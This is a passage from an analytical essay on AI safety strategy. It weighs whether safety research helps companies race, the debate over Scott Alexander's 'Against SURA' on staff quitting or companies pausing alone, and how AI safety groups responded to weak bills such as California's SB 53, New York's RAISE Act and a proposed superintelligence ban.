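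There is little evidence that this has happened. Nobody has shown that a bill failed because legislators expected interpretability to solve the problem. Two of the researchers, Nanda and Marks, have also undermined the reassurance by saying publicly how little the methods can guarantee. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026), another Anthropic employee, lists technical progress on safety, the ability to evaluate risk and the ability to hold AI development back as separate things the world needs to develop AI safely. A campaigner could quote Nanda, Marks or Carlsmith in support of stronger laws.

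The charge that this work diverts people from campaigning is more plausible. But many people who enjoy mathematics would not make good diplomats, so the movement probably loses fewer campaigners than there are researchers.

### Safety research that improves the product

Research can also serve the status quo by making a company's models more attractive to customers. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Alignment researchers developed it partly to get models to do what people want. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. The method then helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. Paul Christiano, who had worked on the method, later argued that companies would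 soon have adopted something similar anyway.

Ren and colleagues measured a related problem in their 2024 paper on safetywashing. For dozens of models, they combined scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one measure of general capability, then checked how closely scores on safety tests followed it. The correlation was about 0.8 for both a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions and a test of moral judgment. A company could therefore expect to do better on both tests simply by building a bigger model.

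Other results depended on the test. More capable models did worse on a safety test that penalizes knowledge useful for making a weapon. Another safety property is *calibration*, which means being confident only when an answer is likely to be right. One common calibration score tracked capability almost perfectly, while another hardly tracked it at all. A company could choose the more flattering score and truthfully report that safety had improved.

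A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better for the people who use it, even when the correlation is high. That improvement would have come without a safety team, however, and Ren and colleagues wanted researchers to concentrate on problems that general progress does not solve. Interpretability can help with such problems when it reveals a hidden aim that customers would never notice. But it has also helped people who design models. In 2022 the developers of H3, an alternative to the usual design of language models, tested their ideas on tasks that came partly from interpretability research.

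### Safety research that lets companies take more risk

A safer technique can also lead companies to hurry. In a model published in 2022 by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and colleagues, competing developers divide their resources between safety and performance, and higher performance makes a system harder to keep safe. When a discovery reduces the resources needed for safety, developers may use the freed resources to improve performance. If they do this enough, the overall risk goes up.

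A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Two companies compete for a prize worth 100, which both lose if there is a disaster. Each can be careful or rush. If they make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning, and if only one rushes, it has a 60% chance. Each careful company adds 2 percentage points to the risk of disaster, and each company that rushes adds 22.

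If both companies are careful, the risk is 4%, and each can expect 96% of 50, or 48. A company that rushes alone raises the risk to 24% and can expect 76% of 60, or about 46, so it does better to stay careful. Being careful is also better if its rival rushes, so both companies are careful.

Now suppose researchers discover a technique that halves every risk. Two careful companies would face a 2% risk and expect 49 each. But a company that rushes alone now faces a 12% risk and expects about 53, so it rushes. Its rival then does better by rushing too. The total risk rises to 22%, more than five times the risk before the discovery, and each company expects only 39.

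In this example, techniques that cut the risk by roughly 19% to 91% would have done harm. A 10% cut would have helped because both companies would still have been careful, and a 95% cut would have helped because rushing would have become safer than being careful used to be. Real companies have more than two speeds to choose from, and nobody knows where the AI industry falls on this scale. If companies are already rushing as fast as they can, they have little room to speed up, so a safer technique simply reduces the risk.

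The example also shows why safety research and limits on speed work well together. If a law made both companies be careful, the technique would halve the risk from 4% to 2%. An advocate who worries about this effect therefore has a better reason to demand such a law than to oppose the research.

### Scott Alexander's argument against stopping alone

If safety research helps companies race, the people who do it may have a reason to leave. Alexander's *Against SURA* rejects that conclusion. He defines SURA as the view that companies have a duty to stop, even alone, and that their staff, including those who work on alignment, have a duty to quit. Under SURA, countries that recognize the danger should also ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if others race on. He also defines it as having "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

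He divides strategies into Plan A, a global pause, and Plan C, which is what happens without one. *Contra Scott on SURA*, a reply by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes a Plan C in which the more careful companies first race to widen their lead. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree to pause among themselves and put all their effort into making one system safe. They then release it at the last possible moment before a less careful company catches up.

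The argument has these main premises, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, summarizes them:

1. A global pause would be best, but it probably won't happen, so much of the hope of a good outcome rests on Plan C.
2. Some actions that help Plan A damage Plan C. A pause needs public awareness, informed politicians and ways to verify compliance, whereas Plan C needs companies full of people who care about alignment.
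3. People should therefore support a pause while preparing for its failure.
4. SURA sacrifices Plan C for a better chance of Plan A, and may even reduce the chance of Plan A.

Alexander thinks SURA makes sense only if one also accepts some combination of further assumptions. Its supporters might believe that alignment is almost hopeless without a pause, that racing is wrong in itself, that racing uses up valuable time, or that resignations help bring about a pause.

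The first two premises matter most. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a global pause has a 10% chance of happening and would lead to a good outcome 90% of the time. Without a pause, Plan C would lead to one 40% of the time. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 45%. If a wave of resignations raised the chance of a pause to 15% but cut Plan C's success rate to 30%, the overall chance would fall to 39%. But if Plan C succeeded only 5% of the time and the same resignations cut that to 3%, the overall chance would rise from about 14% to 16%. People who disagree only about how difficult alignment is can therefore disagree about whether to quit.

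Statements from inside Anthropic in September make Plan C look weaker. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Nolan reports that he also said Anthropic had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. But Alexander's argument requires only that the careful company be better than its rivals, and these statements don't show that a less careful company would do better.

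Plan C also requires its companies to recognize the last safe moment to stop, using the unclear tests evaluators now have. If a company stops too late, its extra care will not help.

### Replies from people who want companies to stop

Mowshowitz accepts that a pause may well fail and that Plan C deserves preparation, which he considers Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks the preparation is a task for the world as a whole, so one group can campaign for companies to stop while another works on alignment. He accepts that an extreme version of SURA could damage Plan C, but tentatively expects reasonable versions to help it on balance. He also denies that the people around Alexander have reached a consensus in favour of SURA.

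Irving thinks Alexander attacked a strawman, and says Alexander admits this deep in the post. Under the temporary pause Irving proposes, the company would keep the people Plan C needs. How much of its lead it would lose depends on how long it pauses. A company three months ahead would lose up to half its lead in six weeks, and all of it in three months if its rivals kept going at full speed.

Irving's position also shows that someone can want companies to stop without thinking alignment is hopeless. He is chief scientist at Resolution, a new organisation, and used to work at AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute. In August he debated alignment with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). Yudkowsky said aligning superintelligence was beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

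The economics blogger Nicholas Decker took Alexander's side. In *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026), he argues that monitoring a model or delaying it costs money, so only a company with a lead can afford much of either, and that if the leaders paused, others would catch up and take greater risks. This fits the trade-off model, in which close competition makes rushing attractive. (The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker writes that his views are independent.) He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. If he is right, a short pause now would do little to prevent a disaster, but a careful company that paused would also have time to recover its lead.

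Buterin's objection in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) is mainly moral. He wants people to act in ways that would make the world better if everybody did the same. He argues that racing to build dangerous AI before worse people do fails this test, because every company can think of itself as the good one. He considers Plan C in practice the same as an openly nationalistic call to win the race, although Alexander expresses it more thoughtfully. Buterin says he has only medium confidence in his argument.

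Alexander replied that he favours bargaining too. His first choice is for every government and company to agree on a pause, and his second is for the most careful companies to pause together. He objects only to demanding that the better side surrender if bargaining fails. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes his analogies, which include supporting the Democrats as the lesser evil and not asking Ukraine to surrender. He also would not ask a country to give up all its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

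Ben Pace offered analogies in which the better side is also building the thing that could cause the disaster. In one, drug cartels prepare to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens prepares to do it first in order to arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had defeated the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them too. In another, an AI safety company starts building a doomsday device because it trusts itself more than its competitor. Pace asks whether an employee should stay or quit and condemn both companies.

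Pace's comparisons describe the danger better than Alexander's, because a careful company might build an AI that kills everyone, while voting for the Democrats does not carry that risk. But the Mexican government in Pace's comparison can arrest both groups, and most critics of AI companies have no such power. Someone who can influence only one company still has to consider what its rivals would do. Pace's last analogy fits an employee's position better, because an employee can always refuse to take part.

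### Who holds the view Alexander attacks

Few of the people who replied to Alexander hold SURA exactly as he defined it. In Buterin's summary, it applies only to employees, who should leave and explain their concerns to the media and governments. MIRI, one of the groups most pessimistic about alignment, proposes a coordinated halt. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how countries could build the legal and technical means to stop together, and warns that safely resuming AI development might take decades of research.

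The main difference among people who would stop before others agree is what they would do next:

| | What should stop first | If others keep racing | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Häggström | Anthropic's AI development | Stay stopped | Duty |
| Irving | One company's frontier training | Resume | Strategy |
| Lifland | AI research, to win time for talks with China | Resume as slowly as possible without losing to China | Strategy |
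| Mowshowitz | Work on AI that might kill everyone | Others should have prepared for this | Duty and strategy |

Häggström, who holds that the duty to stop is unconditional, comes closest to the view Alexander defines, and his refusal is principled. Lifland and Irving have a plan for the failure that SURA supposedly ignores.

In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace, the founder of the research group AI Impacts, says she thinks the harm from regulating AI too much is minuscule compared with the harm from regulating it too little. She also thinks a halt is unlikely to last extremely long, because people would not forget about a technology with such large benefits.

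The exchange shows some signs of social pressure. Pace writes that many people find Alexander's position morally wrong, and that people he respects have criticized him heavily. But Pace also says, "The strongest argument must win, not the loudest." The exchange was quite unlike a purity test, since nobody in it proposed excluding Alexander and several opponents named versions of his view that they could accept.

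Another pair of writers, Herd and cousin_it (2026), privately exchanged statements for *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* and revised them until neither wanted to change anything more. They report that they convinced each other on many points. People applying a loyalty test would have had little reason to do this. Still, all these writers chose to argue in public, so they may be more open to persuasion than other opponents of the companies.

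### Whether safety researchers should leave

The best recent evidence that resignations work is Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic in September. Nolan quotes him as saying that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". Hiscott and Hendrycks report that public attention to AI risk surged in the following days, and that company chiefs added to it by calling for a slowdown. The political commentator Matthew Yglesias at first thought little of the resignation, but his *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I* (2026) describes how it became a huge national story.

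It is unclear how much of this other researchers could repeat. Earlier resignations had attracted less attention, and Yglesias noted that Coxon left after the Hugging Face break-in. Hubinger and Marks, who stayed, also publicly agreed with some of Coxon's claims, which made it hard to dismiss him as a disgruntled former employee. Their support would have been less striking if they had already left.

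AI company employees who warn of extinction are suspected of advertising their employer's power. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that experts outside the big companies are just as worried. He cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. His reply answers the charge that companies invented the danger, but not Coxon's complaint that they keep building AI anyway.

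Alexander's fear about selective departures is reasonable. If only the most worried employees leave, the average employee who remains is less worried. Losing everyone who signed July's letter on slowing AI would probably make Anthropic less cautious without stopping it. Their departure would matter less if the company already ignored them. Researchers who leave can still work on safety, since METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute hire people with this experience, but they would have much less access to the models.

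The strategic case for leaving is strongest for someone like Coxon, whose research on training helped make models more capable. For an alignment researcher, it depends on what the company would do without the work. If the company needs a technique to sell a model and would delay the model without it, the researcher who develops that technique speeds the company up. If the company would release the model regardless, the same researcher makes the model less dangerous. A team that looks for hidden aims in models may do neither, but it can discover something that gives the company or the public a reason to stop. Its members have good reason to stay if they can publish what they find, and much less reason if the company can keep it secret.

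## What AI safety groups do when a weak law is on offer

People who argue online about quitting or stopping AI development lose little by being strict. A bill is a better test of how strict advocates are, because a campaign group has to support it, oppose it or stay silent while legislators decide whether to pass it. A group that applied a purity test would oppose laws that regulate AI development without stopping it, or at least turn on allies who backed them.

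### Four bills

AI safety groups have had at least four such bills to consider since 2024:

- SB 1047 (California, 2024) would have required companies that spent more than $100 million on training a model to take precautions against catastrophes, and would have made them liable if the model caused one. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, accepted several amendments that Anthropic had suggested, as Fortune (2024) reported, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it anyway.
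- SB 53 (California, 2025) requires AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. Legislators dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).
- The RAISE Act (New York, 2025) originally required similar frameworks, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed what City & State (2025) called a "complete rewrite", and the final law has lower fines and largely follows California's wording.
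- The Great American AI Act (a draft in Congress, 2026) would require the largest developers to publish frameworks and undergo independent audits, with fines of up to $1 million a day. It would also override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

SB 53 requires little of the companies it covers. The maximum fine is less than 0.2% of a covered company's yearly revenue. Companies send the state only summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and the public can't see those summaries. A company can weaken its safety framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

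Anthropic supported SB 53, telling legislators that the bill would formalise what it and many other leading companies already did and that, without a law, competition might lead companies to cut back on safety. Five months later, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, and SB 53 did nothing to prevent this. The law therefore probably has little direct effect on risk, though it requires companies to explain such changes publicly.

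### Where the groups stood

The committee published lists of SB 53's registered supporters and opponents. The table compares six AI safety groups using those lists and the groups' own statements.

| Group | Position on SB 53 | Related positions |
|---|---|---|
| Encode | Supported, as a sponsor | Co-sponsored SB 1047 |
| Future of Life Institute | Supported while asking for more | Criticised the veto of SB 1047 |
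| Center for AI Safety | None registered | Its lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047 |
| PauseAI | None registered | Wants an international pause |
| ControlAI | None registered | Wants a ban on superintelligence |
| MIRI | None registered | Wants an international halt |

None of the six is known to have opposed SB 1047, SB 53 or the RAISE Act for being too weak. This counts against the charge that AI safety groups reject partial measures as a test of purity.

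Encode, a student-founded advocacy group, helped write both Californian bills, SB 1047 and SB 53. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi defended SB 1047 on Encode's behalf against members of Congress who wanted Newsom to veto it. The Future of Life Institute comes closest to conditional acceptance. Aguirre (2024), in *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047*, called the veto "incredibly disappointing". When Newsom signed the much weaker SB 53 a year later, Kleinman (2025) called it a landmark for the institute's cause but said that "more work remains". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* also described SB 53 as the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047.

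The other three are harder to interpret. A group can back a bill in public without registering, and ControlAI is based in London, so it had less reason to follow a Californian committee. They may have lacked the time to work on the bill, or they may have disliked it and decided not to help. But a group that thought SB 53 was dangerous cover for the industry could easily have registered against it, and none of them did.

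Some advocates who want much more than SB 53 offers still registered support for it. They included the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, and the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that has called for a treaty to pause the most dangerous AI training.

All nine registered opponents were industry bodies, though some complained that the bill covered too little. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations wrote that small companies could also build dangerous models, and that leaving them out failed to address "very real risks". In the same letter they objected to the size of the fines and asked for 60 days to correct violations before any penalty, which suggests they were not holding out for a stricter law.

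### Opposing a federal law that replaces state laws

Two other safety groups did object to a weak law, the federal draft of June 2026. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said overriding state laws would be a "generational mistake". His group paid for advertisements urging one of the draft's sponsors to change course. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said it fell short and did not justify stopping states from passing their own safeguards.

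Both objections look strategic. Steinhauser said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", which describes a version he could accept. The draft is in some ways stronger than the state laws it would replace, because it restores the independent audits that California dropped and fines companies by the day. Carson objected that the draft would turn today's minimum into a ceiling while the technology was changing quickly.

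The override would expire after three years, which is short for most industries. But it would cover state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, so it would presumably also stop a state from pausing or banning the training of dangerous ones. Anyone who expects the greatest danger within three years has good reason to object, while someone who thinks only a national law or a treaty could restrain the companies would lose much less by accepting it.

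In July the draft's sponsors introduced part of it, including the audits, as a separate bill called the FRONTIER Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

### A ban and a declaration

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is much closer to a full remedy. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it in September 2026, and it has not become law. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would permanently ban AI that can match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could overthrow the government. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty".

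The first definition may be too broad, because a prosecutor could argue that today's best models already meet it. Even this bill would let some advanced development resume once the rules were in place, so advocates of an indefinite halt would have to decide whether to accept it.

Sponsors of a bill to ban artificial superintelligence used AI companies' weaker promises to argue for it. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, quotes Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic promising to stop or pause if their technology outpaced their safeguards, and presents the bill as a way to hold them to those promises. Campaigners who expected the promises to make a ban harder to demand did not foresee this use of them.

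The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 has no legal force. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers commit to disclose known risks and to build ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. They also promise to support outside evaluations "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in a way "consistent with existing practices", so a company could keep that promise without changing anything.

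The Dutch government lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, while Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

CeSIA is right to complain that the text has little force, since it sets no common limits on risk and no penalties. But the shutdown commitment is worth having if companies carry it out, because SB 53 requires nothing so specific. Nobody outside the companies can easily check whether they do.

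Five days after the signing, the French group Pause IA planned to march from the American embassy in Paris to the Chinese one to demand an international treaty (Boero, 2026, *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris*). Even after the Paris Call, these campaigners evidently didn't believe that governments had the problem under control.

### What refusal costs

Critics of refusal say it loses allies and access. SB 53 is good evidence that supporting a weak law can bring groups together. Its supporters included the state's federation of labour unions, children's advocates, AI safety researchers and Anthropic, and the state senate passed an earlier version by 37 votes to none. In a joint letter hosted by Encode (2025), the coalition asked Newsom to back the bill, compared AI with social media and said legislators had failed to act in time before.

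The claim that a group with stricter demands would be shut out is mostly conjecture. ControlAI openly campaigns for a ban, yet by the end of 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had supported its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. Politicians may not mind a demanding group if it is polite and clear about what it wants. Companies may mind more, but METR publicly criticized Anthropic and later got closer access.

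Another claimed drawback is the effort that advocates spend arguing with one another. The dispute over whether a company should stop even if others don't took up the time of several capable writers in the autumn of 2026. But nobody has measured how much time such disputes take, or what the writers would otherwise have done. Some of the arguments also changed people's minds, so the time wasn't all wasted.

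The claim that refusal steers talented people away from useful work also rests on guesses. Campaigners discourage people from joining AI companies, and the adviser to ControlAI wanted evaluators and their donors to do something else. Showing that this does harm would require knowing how many people took the advice, where they went, and whether their old work reduced risk. Coxon's resignation suggests the opposite, given the attention it drew, but it is a single case.

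The most serious potential harm from rejecting a partial measure is that a risk it would have removed stays in place. Germany's reactor closures show that this harm can be large in other fields. AI has no clear example, because no safety group's refusal appears to have blocked a law. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after many technology companies had lobbied against it, while the safety groups involved had spent months trying to save it.

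The legal research group LawAI describes one danger of having no law. By its account, an AI problem apparently caught the American government by surprise, and the government improvised a heavy-handed response. It used powers that nobody had designed for AI systems and gave the affected company no due process. LawAI wanted legislation to fix this as soon as possible. Its argument gives campaigners a reason to improve the federal draft and some reason to hesitate before blocking it, but doesn't show how much risk the draft would remove.

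### What refusal gains

Supporters of refusal expect it to make their public message clearer. A campaigner who says "ban superintelligence" is easier to understand than one who praises a disclosure law and then explains its defects. The public also seems receptive. Common Dreams reported a September poll in which more than two-thirds of American voters agreed with the proposal from Sanders and Casar.

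Such polls suggest that a demanding message can be popular, though support often falls once opponents advertise against a bill. But they aren't evidence that a group has to refuse weaker laws to deliver that message. The Future of Life Institute, for example, supported SB 53 and still said publicly that more was needed. Nobody seems to have tested whether the public understands a group's demands better when the group rejects weaker laws.

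The argument that refusing a weak law improves a group's bargaining position has more support. City & State reported that Hochul at first treated her rewrite of the RAISE Act as her best offer, and that New York's legislators could not accept it. They kept negotiating and won back some of what she had removed. But the legislators had leverage that a volunteer group lacks, because they had already passed their own bill and Hochul had to sign something or take the blame for a veto.

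After Newsom vetoed a strong AI safety bill in California, he commissioned a report from a group of experts. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, their recommendations mostly mirrored the policies he had rejected but left out any serious discussion of liability. The report led to SB 53. Asking for a lot in 2024 may have helped California get something in 2025, but the state spent a year with no law, and the one it passed was weaker than the vetoed bill.

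Federal offers improved during 2026. The June draft combined audits with an override of state laws. By September, Senate negotiators were discussing a bill that would also let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The Hugging Face break-in, which became public between the two proposals, probably explains the improvement better than any advocate's decision to reject the June draft and wait. Neither proposal has become law, so waiting has not yet produced any protection.

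The strongest evidence for refusing a weak law comes from how California's SB 53 affected New York's RAISE Act. Technology lobbyists argued that state laws should be uniform and used SB 53 as the model when they negotiated changes to the RAISE Act, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). This looks like lock-in, because a weak law in one state helped to weaken a stronger bill in another. New York still went further than California in places, for example by creating an office to oversee AI developers. And without a Californian law to copy, Hochul might have vetoed the RAISE Act altogether, as Newsom had done with SB 1047.

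### One law under three sets of assumptions

The break-even share can show what someone must believe to refuse a law like the FRONTIER Act. Suppose the law would require independent audits of the largest AI developers and let states set stricter rules. The full remedy is an enforced international halt.

The figures below are invented, since nobody has measured the real effects. In the first case, the law distracts people slightly from the campaign for a halt. In the second, it makes legislators complacent. In the third, it gives governments inspectors and experience that make a halt easier to agree on.

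| | Slight distraction | Complacency | Stepping stone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a halt if advocates refuse (*p*) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of a halt if they accept (*q*) | 9% | 5% | 12% |
| Share of the risk that audits remove (*r*) | 3% | 4% | 1% |
| Break-even share | 1.1% | 5.3% | −2.3% |
| Better choice | Accept | Refuse | Accept |

Advocates should refuse the audits in the case where the audits work best, and accept them in the case where they hardly work. These answers stay the same if *r* is 3% in all three cases, but two of them change if *q* is 9% in all three. Acceptance becomes better in the complacency case, and refusal becomes narrowly better in the stepping-stone case, because audits that remove 1% of the risk no longer make up for the lost chance of a halt. The answer therefore depends on the assumption about how the law affects the chance of a halt.

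Refusing a weak law is justified only if passing it would make a halt less likely by a fairly large amount. If audits remove 3% of the risk and a halt has a 10% chance without them, refusing makes sense only if the law would reduce that chance to below about 7.2%, a drop of more than a quarter.

A more hopeful campaigner could reach a different answer. If a halt has a 40% chance and accepting the law lowers that chance by a tenth, *q* is 36% and the break-even share rises to about 6%. Audits that remove 3% of the risk would then not be worth accepting. Two people who agree about everything else may disagree about a weak law because one of them thinks a halt is more likely.

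Most AI safety groups' decisions to support or oppose a law don't determine whether it passes, although all of this assumes they do. SB 53 would almost certainly have passed without Encode's endorsement, though perhaps not without the work that Encode and the other sponsors put into writing and defending it. As with Anthropic's 14-day wait, a group that can't change the outcome only has to consider which public position would do the most to bring about a halt.

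There is little direct evidence about how AI laws affect demand for a halt. Malhotra and colleagues and Kim and colleagues ran experiments on companies' voluntary steps, but neither team asked about AI or about weak laws. In the year after Newsom signed SB 53, demands for stronger action grew, and Sanders and Casar announced their ban. That would be hard to explain if the law had made people much more complacent, but the break-ins of 2026 could have hidden a smaller effect. Researchers could test it fairly cheaply by telling half the people in a survey about California's law before asking everyone whether AI development should stop.
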